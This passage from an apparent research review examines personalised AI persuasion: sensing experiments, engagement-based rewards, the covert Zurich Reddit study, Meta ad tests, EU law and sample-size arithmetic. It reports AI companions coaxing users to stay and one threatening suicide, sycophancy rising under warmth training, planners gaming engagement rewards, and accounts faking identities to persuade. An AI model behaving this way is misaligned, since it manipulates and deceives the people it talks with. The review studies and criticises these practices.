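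Perceived persuasiveness and attitude change did not always move together. One participant considered the chatbot's points valid but kept a strongly held opinion. After disclosure, perceived persuasiveness fell sharply, but the researchers found no corresponding drop in attitude change. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity could also have affected the ratings. Even after disclosure, one participant couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

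Converted to a 0–100 scale, the extra attitude shift is about 9.5 points, more than 20 times the gain from personal data in the UK political study. The interval, about 1 to 18 points, is too wide to support such a large estimate with confidence.

It is also unclear whether the signals caused the shift, because only the sensing condition included instructions to adapt. In an earlier check, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of responses when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15.1% with instructions alone and in 2.8% with signals alone. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but the judges did not test whether the model had identified emotions correctly, which is uncertain because a faster heartbeat could mean anger, interest or nerves.

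The model may instead have become more persuasive by asking fewer questions and making more direct statements. In the UK study, strategies that relied on encouraging people to talk also did poorly. An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the instructions the same and secretly giving the model another participant's signals. If the advantage remained, it would come from the change in style rather than a better understanding of the individual.

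### Four outcomes that can come apart

Liking is how much someone enjoys the agent, and attachment is how much they want to continue the relationship or would miss the agent if it disappeared. Both can differ from engagement, which is the time and attention the person gives the agent, and from persuasion, which is a change in the person's beliefs or actions.

Suppose Martin chats with the children's hospital's agent every evening because he enjoys its company. He would be upset if the hospital removed it, but he has never considered donating. He scores high on liking, engagement and attachment, and zero on persuasion. Another user, Ruth, reads the budget, donates £5 after four minutes and never returns. She has low engagement and no attachment, but the agent persuaded her.

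Attachment can also continue after liking fades. Martin might tire of the agent's jokes and still feel uneasy about missing an evening. In the companion trial, the participants whose liking fell as their sadness at parting grew were moving toward this state.

Even within a single conversation, more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion. In the sensing experiment, conversations with sensing on were 0.77 turns shorter on average but moved opinions further. Some engagement is still necessary, since an agent can't make its case to someone who leaves after the greeting.

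### Engagement as a reward

A developer might reward a planner for engagement because replies are easy to count, while changes of mind are hard to measure. Suppose the hospital's planner earns one point for every further reply from a visitor. Each time it makes small talk, the visitor stays and replies with probability 0.9. If it makes only small talk, it can expect

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

more replies. Asking for a donation makes half the visitors leave. If the planner asks once and then returns to small talk, it can expect 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5 more replies. The best policy under this reward is never to ask.

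Adding w points for a donation helps only if w is large enough. If 30% of visitors give when asked, asking is worth 5 + 0.3w, which exceeds 9 only when a donation earns more points than about 13 replies. If w is lower, the planner will keep postponing the request. TRIP penalises each turn, which instead encourages the planner to ask sooner.

Companies that run companion apps face a similar temptation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, report that users of the companion platform Character AI spend four times as long in conversation as users of ChatGPT. In the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), the researcher Julian De Freitas explains that a goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to delay them.

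In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), a diary and interview study, 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions reported that the companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is, and users' accounts can't establish whether developers directly trained for it. But a planner could learn these tactics if its reward depended on keeping people in the conversation.

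Rewarding appeal can also lead an agent to agree with people instead of persuading them. In tests, the companion trial model's sycophancy score, which measures how readily it agrees with users, rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. If Martin thinks that charities waste all their money, a planner rewarded for keeping him in the conversation may learn to agree with him.

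The timing of the reward also matters, because a developer would see an 11-point advantage for friend-like models in ratings from the first conversation but only a 4-point advantage in ratings from the twentieth. Later ratings give a better estimate of lasting appeal, but a planner rewarded for return visits could learn to make users dependent.

Attachment might eventually change what people do. Suppose Martin's agent says it would be hurt if he didn't help the hospital, and he gives £20 to avoid disappointing it. The planner has succeeded on both engagement and donations, but Martin has learned nothing about the hospital. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The agent's invented feeling is not such a reason, and under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition the agent has deceived him.

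A reward based only on donations would have the same flaw, because it would treat Martin's gift and Ruth's alike. An experimenter could detect the difference by having some people hear the case for giving from an agent they already know and others hear the same case, word for word, from an unfamiliar one. Since the reasons would be identical, any extra money the familiar agent raised would come from the relationship.

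## Field tests on Reddit and in live advertising

Participants in the trials described so far had agreed to take part in research, and most were paid. Two other studies tested model-written persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Reddit, and a French team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. Both teams compared personalised messages with generic ones, and neither found a clear benefit from personalising.

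### Covert replies on ChangeMyView

The Zurich team chose ChangeMyView, the forum that also supplied the debates in Ψ-Bench. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it replied to 1,061 posts through accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. There were 13 such accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The researchers described their method in an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

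1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies. In the generic group, they saw only the post. In the personalised group, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" group, the writer was a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
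4. Another model picked the best reply in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher reviewed the reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

A model inferred the personal details from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Unlike the analyser in Ψ-Bench, it could answer "unknown". The researchers do not report checking whether its guesses were correct. The profile was supplied to the system, which made no plan for later turns.

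A reply counted as successful if the poster awarded it a delta. For comparison, the team calculated how often direct replies from human users led to a delta, either for the reply itself or for a later comment in the same thread. The results cover the 478 posts that were not later deleted.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
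| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies led the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, or two extra deltas if the groups were about equal in size. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the difference is indistinguishable from chance, and personalising could substantially help or hurt. Reliably detecting a real difference of 1.2 points would take roughly 16,000 posts in each group.

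Training on successful comments seems to have made replies worse. However, the other two groups used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the choice of models may explain part of the gap.

The advantage over human users is much too large to be chance, but the comparison favours the AI. Each of its replies was the best of 16 drafts, while many human replies are quick remarks. A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion, since posters can award one for a small change of view and nobody checks whether the change lasts. The team also had to discard 55% of its posts because of deletions. If some kinds of reply made posters more likely to delete, the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable.

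### The complaint and the abandoned paper

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that it had no power over publication. It added that the project's insights were important, that its risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

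Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The extended abstract describes the study as approved by the university's ethics committee. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance. The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

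Before the apology, the researchers had argued that the replies gave people on ChangeMyView something they wanted, since they ask for arguments against their views. The researchers said that telling them an AI had written the replies would have made the study unworkable. They also said that a researcher had reviewed every comment, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments.

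Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim of low risk because the team had used deception to manipulate people without their consent. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. The moderators objected most to the intervention. They regularly help researchers who approach them first, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its members.

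Downloaded Reddit threads can't show whether a new reply would have changed a poster's mind, so the researchers had reason to want a live test. But the need for secrecy justifies, at most, not telling individual posters. It doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators or why its accounts needed invented life stories. The team also used a model to guess posters' traits and falsely told it that the posters had consented to the study.

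The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. If an account claims to have survived an assault, users may award a delta for the supposed experience rather than the argument, as with the TRIP agent that claimed to be a parent. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) condemns the study as unethical but considers it more realistic because of the deception, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie.

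### Personalised advertisements on Meta

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested openly placed advertisements instead of disguised replies. Three language models wrote 780 ads for articles in the Guardian. Most of the ads targeted women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults over 55, and they used one of three methods:

- **Linguistic personalisation** changes the tone and form of address, for example by being lively with young adults and more measured with older ones.
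- **Conceptual personalisation** adds themes that aren't in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- **Contextual personalisation** emphasises parts of the article that may suit the group, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

For the live test, the team selected high-scoring ads for a single travel article. Each group in the United Kingdom saw five versions: one for each method, a generic ad and an image with no text. Each version ran for three days at €20 a day and reached between 482 and 816 people. The table gives the percentage who interacted with it, for example by liking, sharing or saving it.

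| | Image only | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from any of the three methods. With the four groups weighted equally, 20.5% of people interacted with the generic ads and between 21.5% and 23% with the personalised ones. The margin of error for these differences is a little over 2 percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible, especially from conceptual personalisation.

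Linguistic personalisation appeared to backfire with older adults (p = 0.005). The researchers suggest that some personalised ads may do worse than ads with no text, but older adults interacted with the image alone about as rarely as with the linguistically personalised ad.

Personalised ads often cost slightly less per interaction. Among young adults, for instance, an interaction cost €0.10 with the linguistic version and €0.13 with the generic one. The researchers take this as a sign that Meta's system favours personalised text, even when users don't respond to it more often.

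The researchers also asked 800 people which ads they preferred. Men, women and young adults chose the generic ad most often, but only 37% to 42% found it the most appealing, and the remaining votes were split among three personalised versions. Older adults expected their peers to like the linguistic version best, although it had done poorly with them in the live test.

### How the delivery algorithm changes the audience

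Meta's testing tool assigns each ad to a separate section of the audience. But within that section, an algorithm predicts which users are most likely to respond, based partly on the ad's text, and shows the ad to them. Changing the text can therefore change who sees the ad as well as how they react.

Let d(a, x) be the share of ad a's viewers who belong to type x, and r(a, x) the rate at which that type interacts with it. If g is the generic ad and p the personalised one, the difference between their overall rates is

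Σ d(g, x)[r(p, x) − r(g, x)] + Σ [d(p, x) − d(g, x)] r(p, x)

The first sum is the effect of the new text on the same viewers, and the second is the effect of having different viewers. Meta's results give only the total of the two.

Suppose that older adults who often use the like button interact with 30% of ads and other older adults with 10%, whatever the text. If the frequent users make up 45% of the generic ad's older viewers but only 20% of the personalised ad's, the interaction rates are 19% and 14%. The live test found these same rates for older adults, so a difference in who saw each ad could produce them even if the personalised text put nobody off.

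A further experiment confirmed that the text affects delivery. The team ran ads with no restrictions on age or gender and let Meta choose the viewers. The audience was 63% male for the image alone, but 54% male when the ad included text written in a style meant for women. Contextual personalisation for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%, but older adults' share fell from 14% to 8% when the ad used linguistic or conceptual personalisation aimed at them.

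An advertiser can use the combined result to estimate what an ad will achieve on Meta, but testing whether tailored text persuades better requires choosing the viewers at random. The study also differs greatly from planning for one person, because each ad was a single message tailored to an age group or a gender. In addition, liking an ad is a form of engagement and doesn't show that the viewer was persuaded.

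### Why laboratory effects are hard to find elsewhere

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) showed that AI can out-persuade experts in experimental chats. Later that year, several writers asked why so little AI persuasion was visible outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points to the American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Linch gives such real-world impressions more weight than the experiments and rates AI's persuasiveness between that of an average person and an average professional persuader.

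The best-supported explanation is that attention is hard to get. One campaign that Tadepalli describes used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept going for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted. Chatbot users also have limited interest in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

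Low response rates also limit what personalising can achieve. In the UK political study, personal data increased the effect of a conversation by about 5%. A campaign could gain as much by raising its reply rate from 1.7% to 1.8%, if the extra people were as persuadable as the rest. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people.

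However, reaching people with a message isn't enough to persuade them. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the third of participants predicted to have the most opportunities to discuss the subject averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations with the covert assistant, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. But the arguments didn't change the top third's views any more than the bottom third's.

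This is probably because these conversations were about something else. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat. An assistant could say more, but it might lose users. Even with such brief mentions, people in the covert group found the assistant more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it, although they used it about as much during the study. An agent might keep their attention by making them dependent on it, but the experiment didn't test that.

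Competing messages are another possible explanation, though the evidence is less direct. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opportunity to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days, and 0.034 among everyone. This pattern would appear whether other information soon displaced the arguments or people forgot them. The researchers warn against reading these differences as causal, because the groups depend on what people did during the experiment. They expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections.

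The Reddit experiment suggests that an AI can persuade people despite competing messages. Its replies appeared beside human replies to the same post and earned deltas far more often. But those posters had asked for opposing arguments and were ready to read them, unlike most voters who receive a campaign text. To isolate the effect of competition, an experimenter would have to vary how many opposing messages people receive.

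Persuasion may also be happening on a scale too small to detect. A shift of about 1 percentage point, like the one the covert assistant produced, could not be distinguished from polling error in an election where the polls missed by four points. The midterm results are therefore evidence against a large effect of AI advertising, but not against a small one that could decide a close race.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. That is good evidence about those five, but a report can include only the operations that investigators catch. The Zurich accounts ran for four months and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user raised the concern that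 an AI had written the accounts' comments.

Because of the detection problem, nobody can rule out effects of about a point. But that problem can't explain the gap Velez and colleagues found between covert and open persuasion, because they measured both in the same experiment. Lack of sustained attention is a better explanation for the gap.

### Legal limits on manipulation and profiling

European Union law restricts both the methods such agents may use and the personal data they may process. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise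 have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and this ban also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

These conditions exclude much of what El-Sayed and colleagues would call manipulation. If the hospital's agent invented a donor to get £5 from Ruth, it would deceive her, but losing £5 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The same trick could fall under the ban if it persuaded someone to give away their savings. Using Ruth's profile to choose relevant and accurate facts would not in itself be a prohibited technique. According to the Act's recitals, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

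Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so whether it covers an experiment like the one on Reddit could be disputed even if the researchers had worked in the EU rather than Switzerland.

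The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more directly to user models. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour or economic situation. Profiling is legal if the organisation has a lawful basis and tells people about it. People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the organisation must then stop. Article 22 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, but the choice of an argument will rarely have such effects.

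Article 9 has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and health, which organisations may not process without explicit consent or another listed exception. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. The Zurich team inferred five traits, including ethnicity and political orientation. The exceptions include research with suitable safeguards and data that people have manifestly made public, but a public comment about a football match doesn't necessarily make the writer's inferred ethnicity public.

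The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes political opinions but not age or gender, the traits in the Meta study. An EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, allows online targeting with personal data only if the advertiser collected the data from the person and obtained separate, explicit consent to use it for that purpose. It forbids profiling with sensitive data altogether, so a campaign in the EU couldn't lawfully guess voters' politics from their posting history, as the Reddit system did, and use the guesses to target ads.

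## What the cases measure and why their results are hard to compare

Researchers have tried personalised persuasion on donors, debaters, Reddit users and language models simulating people. Each team chose its own comparison and measure of success.

| Case | Persuadee | What the persuader could personalise | Comparison | Outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion for Good | 1,017 people | Anything the human persuader chose | None assigned | Gift from task pay | End of chat |
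| Jessie | 790 people | Almost nothing, since the agenda ignored the answers to its personal questions | Other opening questions | Gift from $2 of pay | End of chat |
| TRIP | 300 simulated users | Strategy, from notes on the user | Same planner without the notes | Simulated agreement to donate | End of chat |
| UDP | 80 simulated users | Strategy, from a guessed persona | Same planner with parts removed | Model judge's verdict | End of chat |
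| Ψ-Bench | Simulated users with 690 opening messages | Messages, from a guessed or supplied profile | No profile, or a wrong one | Model judge's score from 1 to 9 | End of chat |
| GPT-4 debates | 900 people | Arguments, from six personal details | A human, or GPT-4 without the details | Agreement from 1 to 5 | End of debate |
| UK political study | 76,977 people | Replies, from opinions and often demographics | Similar AI without the data | Opinion from 0 to 100 | One month, for part of the sample |
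| Companion trial | 2,028 people | Conversation, from memory of earlier ones | Same model without memory | Liking and attachment | Four weeks |
| Body-signal experiment | 24 people | Replies, from heart rate and pupil size | Same model without signals or instructions to adapt | Rated persuasiveness and opinion, both from 1 to 7 | End of chat |
| Reddit experiment | Authors of 478 posts | One reply, from inferred traits | Generic AI reply | Award of a delta | The award itself |
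| Meta advertisements | Users in four age or gender groups | One ad, from the group's age or gender | Generic ad | Likes, shares and saves | Three days |

No row combines real persuadees, a planner that chooses strategies for each of them, and a control agent that lacks only the user model.

Converting the outcomes to one scale removes some of the disagreement. Dividing the logarithm of an odds ratio by π/√3, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, gives an approximate difference in standard deviations. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) used this method to convert the 81.2% higher odds from the GPT-4 debates into 0.33 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.22 for GPT-4 with personal details compared with GPT-4 without them. The 0.43-point gain in the UK study comes to about 0.03, if opinions there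 had a standard deviation of 15 points. The last two figures both isolate the effect of personal data, yet they still differ by a factor of more than seven.

The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues can't narrow that gap because it included no generic arguments for comparison. Its 835 participants read either neutral text or political arguments that one of four models had fitted to their profiles. GPT-4's personalised arguments moved opinions no further than the neutral text did.

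### How many people a small effect takes

Suppose two groups of n people rate their opinions, and the ratings in each group have standard deviation s. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The true difference d must then be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, and 0.84 more to raise the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. Solving d = 2.8s√(2/n) for n gives

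n ≈ 16s² / d²

which Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered as a rule for crude estimates. For a gain of 0.43 points and a standard deviation of 15, n is 16 × 15² / 0.43², or roughly 19,500 people in each group.

The standard deviation of 15 is an assumption, and n is proportional to its square. Ratings from 0 to 100 can vary much more than that, but researchers can adjust for each person's opening rating, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the UK study. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.87 with the opening ratings, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 30√(1 − 0.87²), or about 15. Ignoring the opening ratings would then quadruple the number of people needed. The UK results suggest that 15 is realistic. If the study's roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations were split evenly between personalised and generic agents, the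 interval around the 0.43-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 16.

The guess about d matters just as much. *Sample size calculations* applies Lehr's rule to figures from a set of blood-pressure studies and gets sample sizes from 75 to 4,624 people per group. Dalmiere and colleagues planned for about 146 people per group based on the GPT-4 debates. If the UK estimate is right, an experiment on personal data would need more than 100 times as many people per group.

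Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true gain is 0.43 points and each group has 150 people, as in the comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal details. The standard error is 1.7 points, so an estimate would have to be at least 3.4 points in either direction, eight times the size of the true effect, to be significant. This would happen about 6% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases personalising would appear to make the model less persuasive.

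Testing whether a strategy works better on some people than on others usually takes an even larger sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. If N people are divided equally between two treatments, the estimated effect has a standard error of 2s/√N. An interaction is the difference between two such effects, each estimated from half the people, so its standard error is 4s/√N. Because the sample needed grows with the square of the standard error, an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people, and one half as large takes sixteen times as many. An experiment that needs 39,000 people to detect the 0.43-point gain would need about 156,000 to detect an equally large difference in that gain between, say, younger and older people, and more than 600,000 to detect a difference half that size.

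According to a calculation in the same article, an experiment with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such an experiment finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. This is a further reason to doubt the links between personality and strategy in the Persuasion for Good dialogues.

These multiples don't apply to every interaction because, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out, the number of participants needed depends on the interaction's shape. Tailoring requires a crossover, where each strategy is best for some people, and a crossover can be large compared with the average difference between strategies. In the hospital example, citing the accounts beats the patient's story by 1 point among figure-minded visitors and loses by 0.5 among story-minded ones.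 The average difference is 0.25 points and the interaction is 1.5. With a standard deviation of 15, about 12,500 people would be enough to detect it.

However, perfect tailoring improves on citing the accounts to everyone by only 0.25 points, and detecting that gain would take 57,600 people in each of two groups. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that people respond best to different strategies but far too small to show that tailoring improves on using one strategy for everyone.

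### Crediting one move in a conversation

A researcher can randomly assign who receives a single message, but a planner chooses each move after hearing from the user, so different kinds of people receive different moves. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the problem with a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the chatbot down, while the troll trades insults with it. Their traits shape the conversation and may also affect the opinions the researcher measures afterwards.

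Suppose the hospital's planner chooses the patient's story for visitors who sound warm and the accounts for those who sound doubtful. Of the warm visitors, 60% would donate after either one. Of the doubtful visitors, 20% would donate after the story and 30% after the accounts. The story is therefore no better for warm visitors and worse for doubtful ones, but it looks twice as effective in the hospital's records, where 60% of stories and 30% of accounts are followed by a donation. The 2019 corpus has the same problem because persuaders chose their own strategies.

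In principle, researchers could solve this by comparing only conversations that were identical up to the choice, at least for an agent that sees only the text. But almost no two conversations match, because ten strategies over five turns allow 100,000 sequences, even before counting what the user says. Researchers therefore have to group conversations that look similar, and hidden differences between the people in a group can bias the comparison again.

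Even a fair comparison between two messages may not show which feature made the difference. A patient's story differs from a page of accounts in form, but it is probably also longer and more emotional. The effect of a message also depends on what came before it. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a chatbot says that it understands the user's concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a respectful exchange, but patronising after a series of dismissive replies.

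### Randomising at each turn

Fresh and Shin suggest that at some turns the software should read the conversation so far and pick the next message at random from a set of acceptable ones. Whenever a visitor expresses doubt, for instance, the hospital's software could choose the story or the accounts with equal probability. Doubtful visitors who heard the story would then differ only by chance from those who saw the accounts, and the records would show the true rates of 20% and 30%.

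Health researchers use a similar design, the micro-randomised trial, to improve apps. According to *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, these trials randomise each person repeatedly, often several times a day, and measure the short-term response. The design can also fit into a single visit. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes a plan to randomise visitors to a mental health screening website at two points where they are likely to leave.

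The main advantage of randomising at several turns is that each conversation provides evidence about several choices. If the software randomises at four turns, the same participants count towards all four comparisons. But the results apply only to the situations in which the software randomised. Detecting the difference between 20% and 30% takes about 300 doubtful visitors for each option. If one visitor in five expresses doubt, the hospital needs about 3,000 visitors to compare two options. Testing whether the accounts work better on doubtful visitors than on warm ones requires a larger sample, because this is an interaction.

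Short-term responses are also hard to measure in a persuasive conversation. A donation comes at the end, and asking for an opinion after every message would interrupt the chat and might itself change people's minds.

Randomising can also destroy the plan under test. The agent's question to Ruth was useful because its next move used her answer. If that move had been random, the question would have looked useless. Researchers can avoid this by randomising one turn in each conversation and letting the planner choose the others, but then each conversation provides evidence about only one choice.

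Some users will also receive a move that suits them badly. Limiting the software to a short list of acceptable replies reduces this risk and makes conversations easier to compare. Fresh and Shin warn that such limits can remove the freedom of expression that makes an exchange a conversation.

### Messages fitted to the wrong person

Ψ-Bench used wrong profiles to test whether accurate information about a simulated user mattered. False personalisation is the same control for human readers, who receive a message that sounds equally personal but is tailored to someone else.

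Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used this control in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Everyone read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of them and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained:

- a generic post
- a post for readers of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity
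- a post for readers with the opposite profile.

For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for young, secular, left-leaning women. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide any part of it among the charities. They also rated how persuasive each post was and marked it "like", "neutral" or "dislike".

In the first experiment, people with academic training in behavioural science wrote the human posts, and personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. Falsely personalised posts raised the least, and their share of donations was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of personalised posts. In the second experiment, members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes, and personalised posts raised more than generic ones (p = 0.01).

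| Second experiment | Personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Reaction to GPT-4.5's posts, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Accurate information seemed to increase donations and wrong information seemed to do no harm, but in the ratings the right profile added nothing and the wrong one lowered the score. Including human writers in the first row doesn't explain the difference, because donations to GPT-4.5's posts followed the same pattern, although their gain over generic posts narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

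Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they are unsure of their data. The study's ratings support this advice better than its donation results do. Falsely personalised appeals did not raise significantly less money than generic ones in either experiment, whether the comparison was between human-written posts or between posts by GPT-4.5.

Personalising did better in the second experiment, and chance explains this at least as well as their suggestion that the human writers knew their audience. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, yet the evidence of a benefit was slightly stronger for those posts than for the human ones.

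The donations are limited evidence because all six charities drew on the same 10 cents. A personalised post could increase one charity's share at another's expense without increasing the total. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is worth about a quarter of a cent. Using an exactly opposite profile is also a harsher test than most real mistakes would be, because even a profile taken at random from another participant would often have the right gender or politics.

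Other experiments with tailored messages have also had mixed results, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. In one political experiment it describes, GPT-4 tailored messages to up to nine personal attributes, but on average they were no more persuasive than a well-crafted generic message.

### Which outcome to count

Stated opinions are easy to collect, which makes very large samples possible, but people give up nothing by changing an answer on a form. Rated persuasiveness is a poorer measure because it records what someone thinks of the message rather than its effect. In the donation experiments, the rank correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was only 0.34 in the first and 0.38 in the second. For likes and dislikes, it was 0.26 and 0.31. Ratings and shifts in opinion also diverged in the body-signal experiment by Wei and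 colleagues.

Donating money is better evidence that someone is willing to act, but small changes in giving are hard to detect. If 45% of people donate to a generic agent, as they did to Jessie, and planning raises this by 1 percentage point, an experiment needs almost 40,000 people in each group to detect the difference. The stakes in these studies are also low, and Caffier and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat a bonus from researchers differently from their own money.

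Persistence is even harder to measure. The one-month follow-up in the UK study measured how much of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but not whether the extra gain from personal data lasted. If that gain faded at the same rate, to about 40% of its original size, it would be 0.17 points after a month. Detecting it would require about 120,000 people per group to answer the second survey.

None of the outcomes in the table measures whether people would endorse the change on reflection. Suppose that, a month after their donations, the hospital showed Ruth and Martin their conversations, what the agent had inferred about them and which of its statements were untrue, then asked whether they would make the same decision again. Ruth might well say yes, because the budget she read was accurate. Martin, who gave £20 to spare the agent's feelings, might say no after learning that it had none.

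Such answers would need a comparison group too. Some people defend whatever they have already done, and others might reject a sound argument because they dislike having been profiled. Asking the same question of people who talked to a generic agent would show how common the first reaction is. The UK study asked participants to explain any change in their opinions, but they answered before the researchers told them the study's purpose.

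### A three-arm experiment

A better experiment would compare complete plans. Fresh and Shin show that random assignment allows a fair comparison between whole policies, even though it can't credit the individual moves within them. Participants would complete a questionnaire some days in advance, and a planner would use each person's answers to write a plan, which is a set of rules for choosing the next strategy from the conversation so far. Chance would then decide whether the person talked to an agent following:

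- the plan made for them
- a plan made for another participant, chosen at random
- the best generic plan.

The same language model would word every message and read the real conversation, so an agent with the wrong plan would still answer the person's questions. If the planner updates its user model during the chat, the software could give it another participant's estimates instead of their plan. The developers would have to work as hard on the generic plan as on the planner, and use a separate group of people to choose the generic plan. They would also have to keep the model unchanged throughout and prevent it from learning from one participant how to persuade the next.

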